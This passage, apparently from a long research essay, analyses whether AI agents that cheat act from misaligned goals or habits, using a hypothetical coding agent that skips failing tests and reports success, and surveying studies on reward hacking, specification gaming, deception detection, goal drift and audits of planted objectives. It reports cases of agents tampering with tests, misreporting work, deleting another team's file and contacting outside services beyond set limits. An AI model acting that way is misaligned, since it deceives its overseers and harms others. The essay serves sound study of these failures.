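Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry that such a system might learn a goal that differs from what its training rewarded. In this network the difference is small and harmless. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the channels do not record how long a path is. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make the network take the longer of two routes. The preference for short routes is a problem for the first condition because the network reliably saves steps, yet a search for a state that represents saving steps would find nothing.

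In these experiments, the researchers changed the route but not the aim of getting boxes onto targets. Ulisse Mini and colleagues came closer to changing an aim in 2023, with a network trained to reach cheese in a maze. By editing eleven channels that tracked the cheese, they could partly control where the network went. They concluded that the network held its goal redundantly, in more than one place.

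### Why beliefs are easier to find than goals

Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. This takes more than finding active concepts, because a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the whole proposition is known, the system could believe it, want it to be true or merely be supposing it. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of these attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and the goal of making that move. Chalmers uses "goal" broadly enough to include a thermostat's, so such a log wouldn't require the system to have a mind.

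Probes are better suited to beliefs than to goals, because researchers need correct labels to train a probe. They can label the squares of an Othello board by looking at the board, but to label runs by what the agent wanted, they would already have to know what it wanted. Arghal and colleagues decoded the position of a square described as the goal in the prompt, but an agent trying to avoid that square would need the same information. Researchers can get around the labeling problem by training a model to have a known objective, as they do when they test methods for auditing models.

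Chalmers also discusses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations using a few active features out of millions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature is active when the model is sycophantic. But a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, let alone the aim of flattering them. If a feature were active whenever the coding agent added skip markers, it might likewise reflect how the agent behaved rather than an outcome it was pursuing.

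### Williams on intentions

The philosopher Iwan Williams has looked for states in language models that resemble intentions, which have stricter requirements than goals. He discusses two candidates in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*.

The first is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old" and then gives "up", a model will answer "down". The researchers extracted a pattern of activations that encodes the task of finding opposites. Adding the pattern while a model processes the single word "common" makes it answer "rare".

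Williams's second candidate is the output feature, which pushes a model towards a particular output. An example is the "rabbit" feature that is active before Claude writes its line about the starving rabbit. Williams compares both candidates with five characteristics of intention, drawing heavily on Bratman.

| Feature | What it involves | How the candidates do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Bringing about what the state represents | Some evidence for both |
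| Distality | Concerning the distant as well as the near future | Present, over short stretches of text |
| Abstraction | Leaving details open | Present in both |
| Commitment | Settling on one option and sticking to it | Weakest |
| Planning | Constraining means and other intentions | Fairly strong, mainly for output features |

The evidence for directive function is mixed because philosophers disagree about what a function is. On one view, a state has the function of steering behaviour only if it exists because it steered behaviour in the past. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting other people's text, so a state that steers the model's own writing may be a by-product of that training.

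The main obstacle to calling this a plan is commitment. On Bratman's account, a plan rules out its rivals, but while "rabbit" is active, alternatives such as "habit" are active too, and all of them influence the words the model writes. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B in mind and carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open. They are right that active alternatives don't rule out commitment. But people usually turn to Plan B when something goes wrong with Plan A, whereas a model may end the line with "habit" on some runs simply because the software picks its words partly at random.

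A lack of commitment matters less for goals, since an agent can have a goal that it readily drops. The third condition is a bigger difficulty. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors trigger their tasks even in contexts quite unlike the ones they came from. However, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports that a concept's vector from open-ended questions is nearly orthogonal to its vector from multiple-choice questions, meaning that the two have almost no direction in common. A model may therefore use different internal states to do the same task in two formats. Opiełka and colleagues did find other vectors that were more stable across formats.

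### Why internal methods need behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't tell similar mental states apart without behavioural evidence. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A barrister may proceed as if her client were innocent without believing it. Both states guide what she does, so we would distinguish them by changing the evidence or the stakes, or by asking her outside court. Training a probe on true and false sentences doesn't vary any of these. The coding agent presents a similar problem. If one of its internal states represents a clean report, the agent might want clean reports in general, or it might be treating a clean report as the requirement for one job.

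They also draw on an argument from neuroscience that researchers need to study behaviour before they know what to look for in the brain. Some fish use an electric field to find objects in the dark. Researchers had studied how the fish's brains respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised that prey produce much more local signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they used local signals instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

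This is good advice about where to look, but Friedman and Duede also think researchers can answer many of the most pressing questions about language models from behaviour alone. For example, they cite evidence that text which reads more like a story is more likely to contain invented facts. Behavioural evidence may be enough for a familiar kind of error, but it can't show which of two goals an agent has when both have produced the same behaviour in every test so far. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that researchers have complete access to the inside of a language model, which they never have with people. The fourth condition uses both kinds of evidence, because it requires an investigator to change something inside the agent and then see what the agent does in varied situations.

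Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a more radical objection, which Friedman and Duede report but don't fully share. Cappelen and Dever imagine a brain with a module that constrains its behaviour but isn't part of its neural circuits, so recording neurons would never reveal it. The example is less of a problem for language models, because developers have every weight and activation, and such a module could not be anywhere else in the network. But part of what keeps a whole agent working toward a goal may lie outside the network, in the harness or the text.

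### Three objections

Different systems can have the same goal in different ways, as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Rajcic and Søgaard pressed this objection with their experiment on small networks, and Opiełka and colleagues' results suggest that it can apply even within one model. The objection rules out defining a goal as a particular pattern of activations. But the four conditions describe what a state does, so quite different patterns can meet them. Investigators may still have to search each new model from scratch, although findings may sometimes carry over. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar planning mechanisms in four other networks with the same design.

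A goal may also depend on things outside the agent. Many philosophers hold that a person's thoughts about water are about H₂O because that is what she has encountered, and that someone with the same internal states on a planet with a similar but different liquid would be thinking about that liquid instead. If so, we can't tell what an agent wants from its activations alone. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment in the interpretation, or using descriptions that fit both cases, such as "the clear liquid around here". For the coding agent, "whatever makes this software print no failures" would probably be precise enough to predict what it does next.

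Evidence from mice challenges the first condition. In 2024 Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues trained mice to visit a series of locations in order. Most of the neurons they recorded in one frontal region tracked how far a mouse had got towards its next goal, whatever that goal was. An investigator who found similar states in a language model agent could tell that it was making progress without knowing towards what. However, some of the neurons also fired at a fixed point in the task after a particular step, and together these neurons encoded the steps to come. The mice therefore did encode where they were going, but the information was spread across many cells and was less obvious than the progress signal.

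### What a search can establish

Suppose an investigator finds a state in the coding agent that represents a clean report. She replaces it with one that represents a working program, and the agent then repairs the code by whatever means are available. This would be strong evidence that the agent had a goal when it added the skip markers, even though it wrote no reasoning. To establish that the agent had also weighed a clean report against a working program, she would need to find both outcomes represented during the original run and show that each affected the choice, as the two routes do in the Sokoban network.

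Finding no such state would show much less. The investigator may have used the wrong kind of probe or looked for the wrong outcome. The goal may be spread over many layers, or the agent may recover it at each step by rereading the user's request. The goal may even have no separate representation, like the Sokoban network's preference for short routes. A failed search is stronger evidence if the same methods have found a known goal in a similar agent. The best evidence of habit would be a positive finding, such as a mechanism that responds to a failing test by adding a skip marker and keeps doing so when the marker no longer produces a clean report.

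## Finding misaligned goals in agents that do not deliberate

If the coding agent adds skip markers only out of habit, locking the test file will probably solve the problem, whereas an agent with a goal may look for another way to reach it where the developer isn't checking. Habits can still do a lot of harm, since one model may leave the same fault in thousands of programs, but they are easier to deal with. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that developers can measure a tendency such as flattery from a model's behaviour and change its training to reduce it. A system that deceived its developers in order to get something might work against both the measurement and the training.

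### Does success at long tasks bring wanting with it?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, argued in 2023 that any AI system that becomes good at long tasks will want things. The world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long task completely in advance, so to succeed, a system has to notice when something has gone wrong and find a new way towards the same target. Soares calls this wanting in a behaviourist sense, whatever is going on inside the system. On this view, being bad at long tasks and not seeming to want anything are more or less the same fact. He adds that the system need not want what its developers trained it to pursue.

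The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with a system whose parts need not want anything. Suppose a model only answers the question "Which action would make X most likely?", and software repeats the question after every step and carries out the answer. The system will steer towards X around many obstacles, but it would steer towards Y with the same model if the question named Y. Christiano objected that arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't change by rewording a prompt, and that Soares's definition doesn't require such wants. Wanting in Soares's sense can also be narrow. A chess program steers towards checkmate against any defence, but does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board.

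A defender of Soares can answer that the whole system is what matters. A coding agent in its loop keeps returning to its target, and if the target is harmful, it makes little difference to the victims which part of the system holds it. That is fair, but if the target comes from the request, people can find it by reading the request. Soares gives a good reason to expect capable agents to get round obstacles, but much less reason to expect a target that stays the same from one request to the next. A misaligned objective that did stay the same would be the hardest to control.

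### Three explanations of the skipped tests

There are at least three explanations of why the coding agent added its skip markers. Training may have left it with a habit of turning checks green, so that the word "failed" in a report triggers a marker. It may have the goal of passing whatever check decides whether its work is accepted. Or it may have the goal of appearing successful to the developer. She could make four changes, one at a time, to find out:

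- *The report stops counting.* A separate system with its own copy of the tests now decides whether to accept the work, although the developer still reads the agent's report.

- *The shortcut stops working.* The developer locks the test file.

- *Another route opens.* A ready-made repair that fixes all three faults with one command is available, and the agent has read about it.

- *The cue changes.* The report calls the tests "unresolved" instead of "failed", and the instructions explain that this means the same thing.

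| Change | Habit of turning checks green | Goal of passing the check | Goal of appearing successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report stops counting | Still adds markers | Works on passing the new check | Still tries to produce a clean report |
| The shortcut stops working | Tries to add markers, then stalls | Finds another way to pass, perhaps a repair | Finds another way, perhaps a misleading message |
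| Another route opens | Still adds markers | Probably uses the repair | Probably uses the repair |
| The cue changes | Leaves the tests alone | Acts as before | Acts as before |

No single change distinguishes all three explanations. If the report no longer counts, an agent with the habit and an agent that wants to look good may both keep adding markers. Offering the repair distinguishes the habit from the goal of looking good, but it doesn't distinguish that goal from the other goal.

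An agent with enough habits can also look as if it has a goal. Suppose training taught it to edit the settings when the test file is locked, and to reword its message when it can't edit the settings either. It would then get around a locked file without aiming at anything. The best evidence for a goal is therefore that the agent finds a route it is unlikely to have met in training. If it doesn't find a route, that proves little unless the developer has checked that it can use the route when asked. As in a devaluation test, she also has to make sure that the agent doesn't read the change, such as locking the file, as an instruction.

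*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) could supply some of this evidence. It plants shortcuts that software can detect in realistic coding tasks, then varies how much the prompt tells the agent about them. Researchers can then see whether a warning also stops shortcuts it doesn't mention. If an agent avoided only the shortcuts named in the prompt and kept finding others, a single habit would be a poor explanation of its behavior.

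### Does misbehaviour need written reasoning?

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, considered whether reasoning would make models cheat less or more. It might lead models to reconsider shortcuts they take by instinct, or it might help them cheat if they do so on purpose. They tested models in eight settings where an unintended action earns a high score. In one, a sales agent that is short of its quota can log an invalid sale. In another, an agent asked to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, can make up a summary of the missing article.

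The researchers varied the reasoning effort of six models, and all six cheated more at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three. But the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, cheated at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any effort level. The results also varied between settings. More reasoning made the Claude models less likely to log invalid sales, but made OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to do so. These models are old, but the results show that an agent can cheat without writing any reasoning.

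The same study compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This training increased cheating by between 32 and 170 per cent. The increase averaged 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Since much of the training used coding problems, we would expect this difference if the models had learned particular coding habits. The smaller increase elsewhere suggests that they also learned something more general. Some of the increase probably reflects greater ability, because the earlier models had more trouble getting far enough in complicated tasks to cheat.

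What a model says about itself can also depend on how long it reasons. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers expressing willingness to be turned off fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. Without reasoning, the model tended to dismiss the question. If an attitude grows stronger as a model reasons, the reasoning might be revealing a goal the model already had, or it might be producing the attitude.

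*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined two versions of o3 saved during training that aimed only at capabilities, not safety. In tests designed to reveal interest in the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, the two versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. They therefore acted on the grader without writing about it in at least 7 per cent of transcripts. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of awareness of grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

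*Why do models task game* finds that models also often misreport their work without a visible plan to do so, writing nothing more revealing beforehand than that they will now summarise what they did. It leaves open how much this reflects an intention to deceive and how much a rule of thumb that happens to deceive. Across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also more often made up plausible answers to impossible questions. The post treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff. Such a tendency might explain the coding agent's closing message even if the agent had no goal of hiding the skips.

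### Changing what a model believes about reward

Højmark and colleagues' main experiment comes closer than any of these comparisons to separating a goal from a habit. They changed what models believed the grader rewarded and checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have looked like a test or an instruction, so they trained the models on invented memos, articles and textbooks that described it as fact.

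Changing only a model's belief about what the grader likes would have given ambiguous results, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

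A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Differences in percentages can mislead when one figure is near 0 or 100, so the researchers mostly compare log-odds. On that scale, the gaps are:

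late version: ln(0.87 ÷ 0.13) − ln(0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 4.2

early version: ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) − ln(0.24 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 0.75

The late version did what it believed the grader rewarded, which is good evidence of a goal. A habit of finishing tasks by any means should have persisted when the model's belief about the grader changed. A model that wanted to please its developers should have done the opposite of what the late version did, because the leadership's preference was always the reverse of the grader's. Højmark and colleagues also tested a copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A narrow habit of cheating wouldn't explain why the model became more responsive to documents about the grader.

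However, these models reasoned in writing, and the late version often stated its choice explicitly. Nobody knows whether the gap would be as large in an agent that writes nothing. The experiment also can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. And the o3 versions had no safety training, so the result is better evidence about what reinforcement learning can produce than about the models people use.

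### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna at medium reasoning effort.

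Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

Some of the results suggest that the agents were trying to get their work accepted. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without that sentence. In the first experiment, the agents that cheated after seeing an example also wrote their own code instead of copying the example. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author.

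But 68 per cent is still high, and other results look more like imitation. In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. This doesn't establish a habit, though, because the rejected code still passed the visible tests, and an agent whose goal was to pass those tests had a reason to copy it.

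Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission. If so, the agents may have been trying to do what was wanted but misjudged what that was. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. A probe for permission in a small Llama model also gave a higher reading when the cheat carried a label (0.49 against 0.35, where 1 means the model had been told it could cheat), but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this adds little evidence.

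The most useful result for finding misaligned goals is that the effect of seeing an accepted cheat mostly ended with the conversation, whereas a goal stored in the model's weights would persist. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

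### What a cheating rate measures

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for commercial models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8 per cent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

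Gray Swan's category of cheating includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The agent may have had a goal of freeing space regardless of the harm to others, or it may have a habit of deleting the largest file. A cheating rate that combines such cases can help a customer choose a model, but it can't show whether the model has a misaligned goal.

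*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the inference that many people will draw from these figures. Two experiments give it some support. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm increased successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28 to 78 per cent. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat in training also began to deceive and sabotage. But both experiments deliberately encouraged cheating, and the tasks in the first were similar in structure, so a habit could have carried over. If a model cheats because a failing test triggers a response, its cheating rate is a poor guide to how it will behave in high-stakes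 work without tests.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every capability evaluation the institute ran. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. According to CyberScoop, the rates were unrelated to the models' capability, which suggests that training methods matter more.

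One incident looks more like the pursuit of a goal than the rates do. 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code that contacted an internet service outside AISI, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Persisting after one route has failed is what Soares means by wanting. But the incident isn't evidence that the model had a target of its own, because AISI had set the target. The model's fault was caring too little about the limits. AISI also says that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive.

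*Principled interpretability of reward hacking* likewise finds that models are more likely to cheat on a hard task after they have tried and failed, and that telling them the task is hard doesn't always have the same effect. An agent with a goal would take a shortcut after honest attempts failed, but a record of failed attempts could also trigger a habit of cheating.

Asking models about their cheating doesn't settle the matter either. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a group that evaluates AI systems, found that models knew their behaviour wasn't what users wanted and disavowed cheating when asked. In AISI's tests, by contrast, less than half called the rule-breaking wrong when challenged. A model can disavow a behaviour and still have a habit of it, just as someone can bite her nails while knowing that she shouldn't. Telling a model beforehand not to cheat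 is more informative. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, this instruction reduced the model's cheating on impossible coding problems from 37.5 to 20 per cent. Changing the request therefore eliminated nearly half of the cheating, but the rest persisted. Anthropic saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

### Goal drift and incoherent errors

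A goal that the user supplies can also fade during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. They told each agent to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and then exposed it to emails and news articles that favoured the other aim. Their main measure is:

goal drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

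If the shares are 0.8 and 0.6, the drift is 0.2. When the prompt merely stated the goal, drift reached 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt said that this was the agent's only goal.

Agents found it harder to switch goals. In another experiment, they first pursued profits as a means of cutting emissions later, and then had to start cutting them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always made the switch, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading.

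The agents might have adopted profit as a goal, or they might have got into the habit of buying certain shares. When Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the first phase with equally long filler, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier outputs with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. Agents that kept the same portfolio but had their history deleted did not tend to drift more after a longer first phase. All this suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their past conduct, which resembles a habit formed within a single conversation. The evidence isn't strong, since most of the correlations between models were not statistically significant. Models that drifted also tended to name a mixed or competing goal when asked what they were aiming at. That could be a sign of a new goal, or they may have been describing their record.

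Some failures may reflect neither a goal nor a habit. In 2026 Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked whether models fail because they consistently do the wrong thing or because they behave erratically. They divided a model's error into bias, which recurs every time, and variance, which differs between attempts at the same task:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose that two agents each cheat in 30 per cent of runs. One always cheats on the same three tasks in ten and never on the others, while the other cheats on every task three times in ten. Counting a cheat as an error of 1, their figures are:

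| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheats on the same tasks | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sometimes cheats on every task | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.7 |

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted, and that larger models were not reliably more coherent. They concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of the wrong goal.

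That may be so, but incoherence doesn't distinguish goals from habits. A habit that an agent follows every time has an incoherence of zero. An agent whose goal is a clean report may add skip markers in one run and change the settings in another, and it will look incoherent to a researcher who scores its actions instead of the result. Gray Swan repeats each variant of its scenarios five times, so its data could show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats consistently in some scenarios or erratically in all of them, which the average of 62.8 per cent doesn't show.

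### Reading the reasoning

The simplest way to look for a misaligned objective is to read what the agent writes before it acts. Most people would accept a written plan to mislead the developer as proof. Smith and colleagues accepted such statements as good evidence about the models of 2025, which needed written reasoning for complicated deception. But anyone who relies only on such statements will classify all silent deception as honest, and this matters more now that models can solve longer problems without writing anything. AISI also found that reading the reasoning missed some of the cheating in its tests, and the method cannot be used on an agent with reasoning switched off.

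Someone reading a transcript can also see goals that the model doesn't have. OpenAI describes a transcript in which a model writes about maximising its reward and wanting to pass, but uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. It's unclear which of these, if any, the model is aiming at. Reinforcement learning could have taught it to produce such phrases before an action it would have taken anyway. A model may also write about deceiving someone because it takes the task to be fiction.

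Striking remarks have misled psychologists before. In the 1970s several research groups taught sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this for an invented name, though Washoe may have signed for the water and then for the bird. Herbert Terrace's group later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs followed prompts from his teachers. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue misaligned goals, was repeating the mistakes of that period. They wrote that researchers were too ready to see human traits, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

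The comparison with Nim is a good warning about transcripts, especially when the prompt contains hints, as his teachers' movements did, but it isn't evidence that models have no goals. Researchers can also give two identical copies of a model opposite beliefs, which nobody could do with a chimpanzee. Højmark and colleagues say they picked their most striking transcripts, but their conclusions rest on comparing such copies.

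### Varying the situation

Researchers can test an agent that writes nothing by changing its situation, which is also how they usually tell learned deception from strategic deception in animals. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner will believe, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines just the same when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

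This method misses goals that appear only in situations nobody has tried. It can also fail if the model recognises the test. In some of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, models sided with users because they thought graders would reward this. However, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that often correctly identified a test of its alignment and still chose the misaligned action.

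False alarms arise because a change in the situation can alter more than the researcher intended. In one prompt that Smith and colleagues discuss, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents, and the president asks it about a break-in. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its character's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. A researcher who counts this reply as a lie assumes that the model was trying to fool someone. In another case, a user said that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter but then often explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would not do.

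A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But in the secret agent test and similar tests, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. If Gemini says it is Qwen because it now believes it, it isn't lying, even though it would say something else in another conversation.

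The coding agent's closing message raises the same difficulty. If the developer opened a new conversation and asked whether a skipped test has passed, the model would probably say no. But that wouldn't show what it believed at the end of the run, when the latest report showed no failures. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually work out one of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions if we know the other two. Researchers can often assume that an animal wants food or safety, but they may be unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model.

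### Auditing for planted objectives

If researchers could recognise a misaligned objective inside a model, they would depend less on what the model writes or on which situations they happen to try. They test audits for such objectives by deliberately giving a model an objective and seeing whether someone else can find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about errors in the reward models that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Separate habits wouldn't produce this behaviour, so the researchers had good reason to say they had given the model a goal.

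Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. The successful teams used the model's behaviour and training data as well as its activations, so the result doesn't show that activations alone would have been enough.

Later work has extended the approach. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short programming tasks their method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They also report that Anthropic found representations in Claude Fable 5 that distinguish training tasks by how easy it is to cheat on them. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.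 This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide, although steering can also lower a model's reward just by making it work less well.

An objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, because the researchers have often written documents describing it. Audits can also miss a pattern that has no representation of its own. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. The program may find each such move separately through its search, without any internal representation of this kind of attack.

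An audit can raise a false alarm if researchers have trained their detector on reflexes. Smith and colleagues cite a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, so a detector trained on its activations may pick up the reflex rather than strategic deception. If that detector flags an agent that acts without deliberating, it may have found another reflex. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception to test a detector properly.

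Researchers could start small with the coding agent. They could train one copy to add a skip marker whenever a report contains the word "failed", and another to produce clean reports in many different ways. They would use changes like the four in the table to confirm that the first copy had only a habit and the second had a goal. Both copies would then skip the same three tests with reasoning switched off, and an auditor would have to identify the copy with the goal from only those runs and their activations.

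## Responsibility for harm done without deliberation

Suppose the developer releases the program with its three faults unfixed, and one of them wipes a customer's records. The customer will want to know whether the coding agent, the developer or the AI company that made the model deserves blame, and who must pay. These questions can have different answers. A company may owe damages for a defective product even if nobody there did anything wrong, and a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone deserves blame but owes no damages.

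### Praise and blame for unreflective acts

Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim despite believing it is wrong, is the standard example of someone who earns praise for an act he doesn't reflectively approve of. Huck does deliberate. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to turn him in. But when two slave-catchers ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't get the words out. He tells them the man is white, and afterwards thinks he is weak and bad.

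Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that Huck may still deserve praise. She holds that someone deserves praise for a right act if they did it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't know that those are the right reasons. Kant's grocer deserves no praise because he charges fair prices only to protect his trade. Huck deserves praise if he held back because travelling with Jim had made him increasingly aware that Jim is a person like himself. If he merely flinched, the way people soften towards animals with big eyes, he didn't act for a reason at all.

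Arpaly treats blame in a similar way. Suppose a woman says something rude that hurts a man's feelings. If she grew up where people say "shut up" all the time and has never met anyone who minds, the hurt is an accident. If she is venting and doesn't care enough about whether she hurts him, she is to blame, and if she wants to hurt him, she is more to blame. She need not have deliberated in any of these cases.

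In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) add that an act can express a person more or less fully, and that the person deserves more praise or blame the better the act's motives fit into their whole personality. Motives fit well if they are deep and don't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. A person therefore deserves less blame for an out-of-character outburst than for one that comes from long-standing contempt. Rival theories instead identify the "real self" with reflective reason or with higher-order desires like those that Frankfurt's wanton lacks.

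*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) objects that Arpaly misreads the novel. Late in the book, Jim's captors lock him in a cabin, and Huck could easily free him. Instead, Huck joins Tom Sawyer in a three-week game in which they fill the cabin with rats and hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth. Huck is delighted with how well the candlestick works. Clarke doubts that Huck ever sees Jim as a person and concludes that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome bad assumptions. Huck had given up such deliberation after meeting the slave-catchers, when he decided to do whatever came handiest.

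Clarke's evidence damages Arpaly's reading of Huck and gives us good reason to value deliberation. It doesn't refute the principle, because a boy who really did act out of respect for Jim would deserve praise. James Montmarquet denies even this, arguing that Huck lacks the belief that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck's response as typical of everyday moral life.

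### Accounts that require control

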